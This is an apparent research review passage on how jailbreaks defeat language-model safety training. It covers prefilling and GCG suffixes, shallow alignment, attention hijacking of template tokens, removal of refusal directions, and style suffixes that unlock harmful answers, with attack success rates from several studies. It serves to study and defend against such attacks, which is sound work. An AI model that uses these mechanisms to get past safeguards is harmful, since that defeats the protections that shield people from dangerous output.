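Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence for the deflationary view in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes how a model predicts the first few tokens of its answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. They compared the chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B with their base models.

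The chat models refused with nearly the same words each time. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test the effect of these words alone, Qi and colleagues placed them at the start of the base models' answers. The following results show the share of instructions that then led to a harmful answer.

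| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who decline a request rarely go on to fulfil it. A developer could therefore make a base model look safe just by raising the probability of a refusal's first words.

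To see whether safety training had taken this shortcut, the researchers measured how far each chat model's predictions differed from the base model's at every position in a harmful answer. For position k, the measure is

D_k = average of D(p_chat(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₍<k₎)),

where y₍<k₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For both models, the divergence was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones. Far enough into a harmful answer, the chat model predicts the next word much as the base model would.

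An extreme case shows why ordinary testing can miss this. Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first word to 0, but the rest of the answer would still follow that word with probability 1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0 × 1 = 0, so the model passes every test in which it writes its own first word. It would still complete the harmful answer if someone else supplied that word.

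Qi and colleagues suggest that nothing in normal training extends the change beyond the opening words. People who write example answers rarely start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful beginnings that would earn a penalty. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with a theorem showing that, under its assumptions, gradient descent updates stay concentrated on early positions for any fixed number of training steps, and later predictions remain close to the base model's.

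Attempts to remove the safety training support the same conclusion. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful instructions it answered rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens of the response and a much weaker one on changes to the rest. This model answered only 4.6%, so most of its safety evidently depended on those five positions.

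### Supplying the opening without a suffix

Prefilling tests the deflationary view more directly because it supplies a compliant opening without a suffix. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. They also gave a version of the model deeper safety training by fine-tuning it on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request, and otherwise it came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The table gives the attack success rates on both versions.

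| Attack | Original model | Deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens supplied | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, Zou and colleagues' requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The original model's results fit the deflationary view that a suffix only forces the opening words. On the same instructions, prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded slightly more often than adding a suffix. Prefilling always supplies the opening, whereas a suffix must first make it likely. Even so, more than 40% of the prefilling attempts failed.

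On the model with deeper training, the order reversed and GCG did better than prefilling. Prefilling almost stopped working, but GCG still succeeded on 18.4% of the same instructions, about four times the best rate for prefilling. If a suffix only produced a compliant opening, it should not beat one that the researchers wrote in themselves.

The table casts doubt on the deflationary view but does not refute it, because the two attacks may have used different openings. The extra training taught the model to recover from the text of harmful answers. GCG aims for "Sure, here is", and the model may have had less practice recovering from that. A better comparison would supply exactly the opening that the suffix produced and vary only the suffix.

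Shallow alignment is still common, although researchers now know how to reduce it. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that every recent open model it tested was vulnerable to prefilling, including models that resisted plain harmful requests. Newer training methods affect later parts of the answer as well as the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 under a standard method to 9.0, and made three models more resistant to prefilling. For models that reason before they answer, *SAVeR²* (2026) describes training that keeps the divergence from the base model high throughout a response to a harmful request. As such methods spread, attacks that only change the opening should become less effective.

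### Blocking the suffix after the opening is in place

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open chat model from Google, and combined each with 741 harmful instructions, which made nearly 900,000 prompts. Some suffixes worked on far more instructions than others.

Ben-Tov and colleagues mainly used attention knockout, in which researchers block only the attention connections from one group of tokens to another and see whether the model's answer changes. When they blocked the connections from the suffix to the chat template tokens that come between the user's text and the answer, almost every attack failed.

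The deflationary view also predicts that result, because the suffix cannot make "Sure" more likely if no information from it reaches the template tokens.

The decisive version of the experiment also supplies the affirmative opening, so the model no longer has to choose its first words. If the suffix only forces those words, blocking the same connections should change little. For most suffixes, however, it still undid more than 60% of the successes. The suffix was therefore still affecting the answer, through the template tokens, after "Sure, here is".

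This is plausible because the model attends to the template tokens again each time it writes a new token, so a change in their activations can influence the whole answer. These tokens may also be especially important for safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the Assistant's turn into the middle of answers and found that harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart from the activations there, and increasingly so as the answers grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the last token of the answer itself. If a model's assessment of harm is concentrated at the template tokens, a suffix that disturbs them could weaken refusal at every later step as well as at the first.

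Knockout is imperfect evidence because it puts the network into a state that never arises in normal use. An attack might fail because the model is disrupted in general rather than because it has lost something specific. Ben-Tov and colleagues also used patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They used 300 matched pairs of prompts, each a successful jailbreak and a comparable failure. Copying the successful run's activations at the template tokens into the failed run tests whether the information there is enough to change the outcome, while knockout tests whether the attack needs it.

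Ben-Tov and colleagues conclude that GCG depends on a "shallow" mechanism, meaning that the suffix acts through the template tokens, the last few tokens before the answer begins. Qi and colleagues use the same word to mean that safety training changes only the start of the answer. Both can be true of the same attack. Shallow safety training makes the opening a useful target for an attacker, and a suffix acting through the template tokens can change the opening and continue to influence what follows.

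The knockout result also means that neither semantic account can treat the compliant opening as the complete cause of the rest of the answer, at least for Gemma2-2B. If a suffix works by corrupting the portrayal of the Assistant, as Marks and colleagues suggest, the corruption has to last beyond the first words. If it works by giving a hidden instruction or suggesting a compliant character, that effect must last too. This would be natural, since a readable instruction applies throughout an answer.

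### How strongly the suffix acts

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of what the template tokens receive comes from the suffix. Attention updates the activation at a position i by adding up contributions from the tokens before it. Let c_{j→i} be the contribution of token j, and let a_i be the sum of all the contributions. In simplified form, the dominance score of a group of tokens S is

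dominance of S at i = (Σ_{j in S} c_{j→i}) · a_i.

The dot is a dot product, which is large when the group's contribution is large and points in the same direction as the total. Suppose contributions are lists of only two numbers, the suffix contributes (3, 1), and the request contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12 and the request scores 4, and the suffix accounts for three quarters of the update. The suffix's second number doesn't affect its score because the request's second number cancels it in the total.

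By this measure, GCG suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much to the template tokens as other suffixes, including readable instructions to agree, while the harmful request's contribution shrank. The researchers call this hijacking because the suffix displaces the request that the model should be answering.

The comparison with readable instructions matters most for semantic explanations. The model evidently processes an optimized suffix somewhat differently from a plain instruction with a similar purpose. But the difference is one of degree, and here too only the suffixes had been optimized, so the same message delivered more forcefully could produce the same scores.

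Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes are more universal than others. Across the suffixes, the correlation between dominance and universality reached 0.55 at layer 20. This makes sense if a suffix that crowds out the request depends less on the request's content. The correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained and does not by itself show that dominance causes universality.

To test whether the unusually strong contributions to the template tokens help cause the jailbreaks, the researchers weakened them while Gemma2-2B was running. Attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, while scores on general benchmarks dropped by about two points or less. Most of the successful attacks therefore depended on contributions this strong, but ordinary tasks hardly did.

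*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reaches a similar conclusion by studying attention sinks, which are tokens, often punctuation or template markers, that attract far more attention from later tokens than their content seems to justify. Tokens in optimized suffixes tend to become sinks, and weakening their influence cut attack success by up to 84%. The study traces this effect to the model's internal signal for refusal. Sinks might also explain why punctuation matters so much in optimized strings. A stray bracket could matter because of the attention it attracts, even if it adds no meaning.

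Optimized strings can also succeed without capturing attention. Eddoubi and colleagues examined successful strings placed before the request instead of after it, and found that attention at most layers stayed mainly on the request. This suggests that hijacking partly reflects the suffix's position next to the template, although attention weights are a cruder measure than dominance, since a token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little.

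### Strength and content

These experiments count against the view that a suffix only forces the opening words. They do not show whether the suffix carries a hidden message or exploits a fault in the network because, as Ben-Tov and colleagues point out, a dominance score measures how strongly a suffix acts, not what it conveys. A large contribution to the template tokens could carry an instruction to agree, evidence of a more compliant character, or a meaningless disturbance that happens to suppress refusal.

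In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) examined which concepts a suffix shifts a model's activations towards. They had language models write pairs of stories that differed in one respect, such as honesty or deception, and took the difference between a model's average activations on the two sides as a direction for that concept. Using directions for 1,036 pairs of concepts related to AI safety, they compared activations with and without a GCG-style suffix at the last template token, before the model begins its response. The suffixes shifted the activations towards concepts such as producing harmful content and disclosing secrets.

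The researchers also pushed the activations the opposite way and graded the answers, with higher scores meaning more harmful help. On Qwen3-8B, the average score fell from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 when they pushed in random directions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. The models refused at most 0.6% of harmless requests under the same treatment. The directions therefore play some part in the attack's success, especially on Qwen3-8B.

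This does not yet show that the suffix carries meaning for the model. The last template token is where the model prepares its first word, so its activation should reflect the answer the model is about to give. A model about to write something harmful might show the concept of harmful content even if a meaningless fault had caused it to comply. The concepts were also chosen for their relevance to safety, so the largest shifts were likely to look relevant to it. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading for one concept may come from a related one.

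One of their findings is harder to explain as a by-product of compliance. On Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher. A model can comply with a plain request without representing it as a cipher, so this shift may reflect how Qwen3-8B interprets the suffix itself. To check, researchers could use prefilling to get the model to comply with the same harmful requests without the suffix. If the cipher concept were just as active then, it would come from complying. If it appeared only with the suffix, the model would seem to be treating the suffix as coded text, which is a kind of meaning, though not a persona or an instruction to agree.

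## How does a suffix stop the model from refusing?

Researchers have also measured refusal at the template tokens, using a direction in activation space that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. In at least one small model, an optimized suffix reduces activation along this refusal direction to the level of a harmless request. This explains why the model stops refusing, but not which property of the suffix causes the reduction.

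### Finding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At a given layer and template token, they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions.

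Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If two harmful instructions produce (4, 4) and (6, 2), their average is (5, 3). If two harmless ones produce (1, 0) and (3, −2), their average is (2, −1). The difference is r = (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product r̂ · x measures how much of an activation x lies along this direction. It is 5.4 for the harmful average and 0.4 for the harmless one.

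This calculation finds a difference, which might have nothing to do with why the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues therefore intervened in two ways. They added r to the activations on harmless instructions, which in the example turns (2, −1) into (5, 3). They also removed the direction from the activations on harmful instructions:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

This turns (5, 3) into (1.76, −1.32), which has nothing left along r̂ and is otherwise unchanged.

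"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests of 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but complied with many when a single direction was removed from their activations at every layer and token. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusal.

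Removing it changed little else. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell in all five models. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the models kept their usual chat personality, which would mean that a model can stop refusing without taking on a different character.

### One suffix in one small model

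Arditi and colleagues then examined a single optimized suffix on Qwen-1.8B-Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses and ran each alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the answer, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation x and the refusal direction r̂. This similarity is r̂ · x divided by the length of x. In the two-number example, it is 0.93 for the harmful average and 0.18 for the harmless one.

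The similarity was very high for the plain harmful instructions and stayed high with random strings added, so extra text alone was not enough to weaken it. With the optimized suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

The researchers next picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. These heads normally take much of their information from the instruction. When the suffix was added, their attention moved to it and they contributed less to the refusal direction. This resembles the hijacking that Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured in Gemma2-2B.

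The result fits poorly with the simplest version of the competing-objectives explanation. If an instruction to agree merely outweighed safety training, the refusal signal could stay high while a stronger compliance signal overrode it. In Qwen, the refusal signal was largely missing by the end of the prompt. The experiment cannot rule out that the competition took place earlier in the network and that the missing signal was its outcome. Arditi and colleagues also say that testing one suffix on one model does not fully explain the mechanism.

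### More than one direction

A suffix may do more than suppress this direction. Arditi and colleagues compared the results of removing the direction with published results for GCG, which optimized a separate suffix for each request. The table gives attack success rates on requests from *HarmBench*. The system prompt is the text that developers place before a conversation, and Llama-2's contains explicit safety guidelines.

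| Model | Direction removed, no system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 79.9% | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 61.0% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 62.9% | 4.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 74.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 74.8% | 84.3% | 83.5% |

On the Qwen models, GCG and removing the direction worked about equally well, as expected if suffixes work by suppressing the direction. On Llama-2 with its system prompt, GCG did better, and on the largest model it succeeded about eight times as often. A suffix that only suppressed the direction should not work better than removing it altogether. The comparison is rough, since GCG could tailor its suffix to each request while the direction was the same for all of them, but it suggests that Llama-2 has other refusal mechanisms that a suffix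 can also suppress.

Later studies found that more than one direction can control refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that cones of directions can do so. A cone contains infinitely many directions, so the one that Arditi and colleagues selected need not be special. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining on safety grounds or because a request is unclear. The directions differed, and the safety-related ones were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The study attributes this to a shared core of refusal features, with other features shaping the style of each refusal.

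A single direction can therefore be useful for controlling refusal even if it doesn't contain everything the network computes about refusal. If a suffix reduces activation along that direction, it has affected refusal, but it may have had other effects too.

### Does the model still recognize the harm?

The harmful instructions Arditi and colleagues used were also the ones the models refused, so the direction the researchers identified may combine the judgment that a request is harmful with the tendency to refuse it. They acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger".

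To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They report that activations at the last token of the request grouped by harmfulness, whether or not the model refused, while activations at the last template token grouped by refusal. They computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.1.

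The grouping alone is not conclusive, because the model might have misjudged the requests it handled wrongly. The researchers therefore asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and it had to reply "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, the reply changed from "No" to "Certainly", but it stayed at "No" when they pushed along the refusal direction.

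The first result is good evidence for a separate representation of harm, because the same push makes a model refuse when no question follows the request, yet here it produced an affirmative word. The second result is weaker evidence, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word associated with refusal. The refusal direction also produced "No" in Zhao and colleagues' example of a harmful request. In reply to a reader, they accepted that this direction may directly produce words of refusal without reflecting a decision to decline.

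They then applied both measures to jailbreaks, including optimized suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. The refusal signal was low across these jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal remained high for some. In those cases, the model seems to represent the request as harmful but comply anyway. Those cases may not include every suffix, and earlier evidence about suffixes conflicts. Arditi and colleagues note that another 2023 study by Zou and colleagues found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

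A suffix cannot change any activation at the tokens of the request before it, because attention only brings in information from earlier tokens. If the last token of a request carries a harmfulness signal, as Zhao and colleagues found, the signal is still there when a suffix follows. The suffix can only stop it from reaching the later tokens where the model prepares its answer. A role-play scenario placed before the request, however, can change how the model represents the request.

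*HARC* (2026) adds that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers, and finds a similar structure in five model families. Where the directions are nearly at right angles, an input can have a strong harmfulness signal and a weak refusal signal. However, *HARC* also reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the answer begins. The harmfulness signal could therefore be strong at the request's tokens but weak by the end of the prompt.

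The semantic accounts depend on the model recognizing that the request is harmful. If the suffix hid the harm completely, the model would take the request as harmless, so answering would not conflict with safety training and the ordinary Assistant would have no reason to refuse. If the model recognizes the harm and still complies, a hidden instruction may have outweighed safety training, or the model may be simulating a character who does not object. However, a fault that kept recognition of harm from triggering a refusal would produce the same behavior, so recognition is consistent with the semantic accounts but does not confirm them.

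Zhao and colleagues' question could test this for suffixes, as long as "No" means "harmful" in half the trials, to control for a general tendency to agree. The experimenters would also have to check that the suffix still works with a question placed near it.

### Comparing suffixes with readable jailbreaks

If suffixes and readable jailbreaks suppressed refusal in completely different ways, correcting for one should do little against the other. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) with 352 harmful prompts and 26 types of jailbreak, including two versions of GCG. For each effective type, they averaged the change it caused in a model's activations at the last token of the instruction. They then subtracted this average, the jailbreak vector, while the model answered prompts on which other types had succeeded.

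Corrections computed from one kind of jailbreak also worked on other kinds. A vector computed from GCG suffixes stopped every previously successful jailbreak in the test, including the readable ones, on Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. A vector computed from instructions to begin with a compliant opening also stopped every jailbreak, including the suffixes, on Vicuna-7B and Qwen. The jailbreak vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Vectors for happiness and for an unsuccessful jailbreak were much less similar to them. Adding a jailbreak vector could make a model comply without any jailbreak in the prompt.

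This is the best evidence that suffixes and readable jailbreaks share part of a mechanism. Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and removed it from each jailbreak vector to find out how much of the shared mechanism concerns harm. The table gives the average share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked after each kind of subtraction.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without harmfulness | Random vector |
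|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

Removing the harmfulness direction eliminated much of the correction on the first three models but almost none of it on MPT-7B-Chat, so jailbreaks on that model must share something else. The size of the drop in the harmfulness signal did not predict whether a jailbreak succeeded. Requests for poems lowered the signal more than most other jailbreaks but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna-13B. A prompt that casts the model as an evil confidant lowered it much less on Qwen but succeeded about 96% of the time.

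The harmfulness direction here is also closer to Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction than to a pure measure of whether the model recognizes harm. Ball and colleagues computed it from harmful and harmless questions, and adding it makes models refuse harmless questions. Subtracting a jailbreak vector, which points largely the opposite way, could therefore work by making the model more likely to refuse in general, which would stop many jailbreaks regardless of their cause. The correction also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by as much as 16 points on Qwen, the model where it worked best.

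Results for classifiers differ from those for corrections. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak will succeed. The study used the ten most successful attacks and held out one at a time. On the held-out attack, the probes' average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

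The two results are compatible. A probe has to recognize how a new attack changes the activations, but a correction only has to restore refusal, so the same correction could work on attacks that cause compliance in different ways. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues for explaining each successful prompt separately, since one jailbreak may suppress a concept that another leaves alone. Its method looks for the smallest set of changes to recognisable concepts that makes the model refuse a given prompt.

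### Circuits and competing objectives

Circuit studies try to trace these routes. A circuit is a small part of a network that can reproduce a particular behaviour on its own. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that makes Llama-2-7B-Chat start its answer with "Sure" when a GCG-style suffix follows a harmful request. They examined a circuit containing 0.05% of the connections between the model's components. Its most important components attended to tokens from the system prompt, the request and the suffix. The researchers read this as support for competing objectives.

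Whether the suffix shifts the model towards another character or exploits a fault, the system prompt, the request and the suffix should all matter. The choice between "Sure" and a refusal depends on the request, and the suffix changes that choice, so a circuit that explains the choice should respond to both. On the character-based account, the system prompt also matters because it describes the helpful and respectful assistant that the suffix shifts the model away from. If the suffix exploits a fault, it interferes with how the model processes the rest of the prompt, which includes the system prompt and the request.

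The measurement is also less direct than "attended" suggests. For each component, Mehrbod and colleagues listed the two tokens that produced the largest activations. A large activation does not show whether a component favours "Sure" or a refusal, and competing objectives would require some components that favour each. A better test would measure the direction of each component's effect, then check whether the suffix strengthens the push to comply or weakens the push to refuse. The study examined only suffixes. Running the better test on readable instructions too would show what competition looks like when the prompt really contains an instruction.

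Its intervention provides more evidence about the opening words. The researchers disabled a larger circuit, containing 5% of the connections, while the model chose its first token, then restored it for the rest of the response. In the best case, the model refused 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 48% on another. Inserting a random first token instead produced refusals about 30% of the time. However, with the circuit disabled, the model often produced the same repetitive opening whatever the prompt, so the circuit may be needed for starting answers in general and have no special connection with jailbreaks.

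Two other studies from 2026 look for the parts of a model responsible for jailbreaks, but neither reveals much about suffixes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tested 30 readable attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and four succeeded. Success correlated with changes in the paths information took through the network (r = 0.46), but not with the suppression of features they considered relevant to safety. They conclude that jailbreaks go around safety mechanisms without switching them off.

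That does not contradict the evidence for suppressed refusal, because the comparison could hardly have detected it. Wagle and colleagues compared each attack with a harmless prompt, such as a request for a cake recipe, which the model would not refuse anyway. Disabling the three features that had grown most in each successful attack did not restore refusal in any of the four cases. When the researchers extended the study to 500 pairs of prompts on unrelated topics, their path measure was zero for every pair, because it can only compare paths that both prompts use.

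In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) amplified groups of features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on harmful words in ordinary requests. This made 17.4% of the answers more harmful, compared with 6.0% when they applied the same changes to harmless rewrites of the requests. Their only optimized suffix was a three-token baseline. They optimized it to alter internal features, not to produce a compliant opening, so it was not a GCG jailbreak in the usual sense. The study shows that amplifying these features can make Gemma's answers more harmful, but not that jailbreak suffixes amplify them.

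### Different causes of the same suppressed refusal

Suppose that compliance depends on a prompt only through R, the strength of the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. Then

P(comply | R, cause) = P(comply | R).

In the equation, the cause affects whether the model complies only by changing R, the refusal signal. A hidden instruction, a compliant character and a fault in the network could all lower R by the same amount, and raising R would restore refusal in each case. The results for Llama-2 and MPT suggest that real models fit the equation less neatly. But the equation shows why we can't identify what lowered R from a low value of R or from a correction that works on several jailbreaks.

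When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the models complied even though the prompts contained no added instruction, character description or suffix. Suppressing refusal therefore does not require adding a message to the prompt.

Ordinary, readable instructions about the format of an answer can have the same effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a model to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter suppresses refusal, and measures this in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with the same difference of averages.

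The shared step shows that suffixes and readable jailbreaks have at least something in common inside the model, but readable jailbreaks could still work through meaning while suffixes exploit a fault. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to look earlier in the network, at what the suffix's tokens represent when the heads that normally produce refusal attend to them.

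## Do suffixes activate learned concepts or exploit flaws in the network?

A suffix's tokens may represent something the model learned from ordinary text, or they may exploit a flaw in how the network stores and combines what it learned. Image recognition researchers have debated the same two possibilities since 2019 about adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier mislabel them. Some think the alterations contain real patterns that people cannot see, while others think they exploit quirks of a particular network.

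### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry it looks. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that it helps to predict the label. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

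average of [smallest value of y · f(x + δ) over allowed changes δ] > 0.

Useful features that fail this test are non-robust. Training optimizes a classifier only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. An attacker can then change the texture without changing the ears and tails.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, so that a standard classifier misclassified each one. They then changed the labels to match the mistakes, so a picture that was plainly of a dog might be labelled "frog". They chose the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a frog. They trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

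| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random false labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, false labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because a classifier that relied on visible shapes would have learned to label dogs as frogs and failed the test. The classifier scored above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, so the alterations must have contained information that helps a classifier recognize real frogs.

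Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a partial alternative explanation for the random-label result. Altering a picture towards "frog" can add faint traces of features that people see, and these traces explained at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the fixed rule controls for this, because under that rule visible features point to the wrong class.

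The word "nobody" misled a classifier in 2019 because it was common in contradictions. An optimized suffix might similarly contain patterns that predict compliance in ordinary text, though, unlike "nobody", these would be invisible to a reader.

However, a feature in this sense need not have a meaning that people can put into words. For example, the texture that predicts "frog" does not depict a frog. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation of their behaviour can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If suffixes work this way, they use something the model learned, but they may still not translate into a character or instruction.

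### Accidents of a single network

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain no such information. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fool one classifier but not ten others trained in the same way from different random starting points. These alterations fooled the intended classifier 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary alterations fooled a new one 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to assign the false labels. The new classifier labelled 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% when the experiment used ordinary alterations, because it had learned to go by the visible shapes and so gave the false labels.

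In a second example, the task was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But changes of 0.01 could fool a network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels. Black and white squares have no invisible texture for the network to learn, so this weakness came from the training.

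Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They had claimed that ordinary attacks exploit useful features, and that fixing bugs would therefore not be enough to make models robust. They wrote that they had never ruled out adversarial examples that are bugs.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They showed each altered picture to four other networks trained in the same way. If those networks' answers hardly changed, the alteration probably exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network. When the attacker could change pixels very slightly, a sizable share of successful attacks exploited such flaws. With larger changes, most attacks manipulated features that the other networks also used. They think the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

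They also found that accidents are more fragile. After random flipping, cropping, rotation and recolouring, about 86% of the pictures built to fool only one network regained their correct label, whereas about 95% of ordinary adversarial pictures kept the false one.

Optimized strings look like accidents by this second test. When Cherepanova and Zou deleted a single token from their harmless strings, more than 80% stopped working, although deleting one of twenty tokens may be a more drastic change than cropping a picture. The size of the alteration is evidence against accidents, because GCG can replace every token of the suffix and doesn't have to keep the change imperceptible. If language models resemble image classifiers in this respect, such a search has plenty of room to find real features. Suffixes that work on several models also suggest shared features, although a shared flaw could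 have the same effect.

### Harmless styles that weaken refusals

In language models, an experimenter can choose a recognisable feature, build a suffix for it and test whether the suffix weakens refusals. Wei Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with writing styles in *Unleashing the Unseen*. They took 1,000 harmless prompts and had Llama-2-7B-Chat rewrite the answers as poems or numbered points. They used GPT-4 to remove anything harmful or of poor quality, then searched for one suffix per style that would make a model answer any prompt in that style.

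Each suffix was tested on 500 other harmless prompts, to see whether it imposed the style, and on 520 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the answers. These are the results for suffixes made of real tokens.

| Model and style | Harmless answers in the style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, poems | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, numbered points | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B, poems | 77.0% | 66.8% |
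| Mistral-7B, numbered points | 88.4% | 88.3% |

The search used no harmful text, and its targets were not agreements to a harmful request. The suffix for numbered points still made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer two thirds of the harmful requests. The Mistral figures are harder to interpret because that model, which Zhao and colleagues describe as weakly aligned, would probably have answered some of the requests without a suffix.

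On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two suffixes imposed their styles about equally well, but only the numbered-points suffix weakened refusals. The same difference appeared when the researchers optimized lists of numbers that match no real tokens, which gives the search more freedom. In that test, the poem suffix imposed its style on 96.4% of harmless answers but unlocked only 3.8% of harmful ones, while the numbered-points suffix unlocked 99.4%. So a suffix can strongly control the style of an answer without affecting safety.

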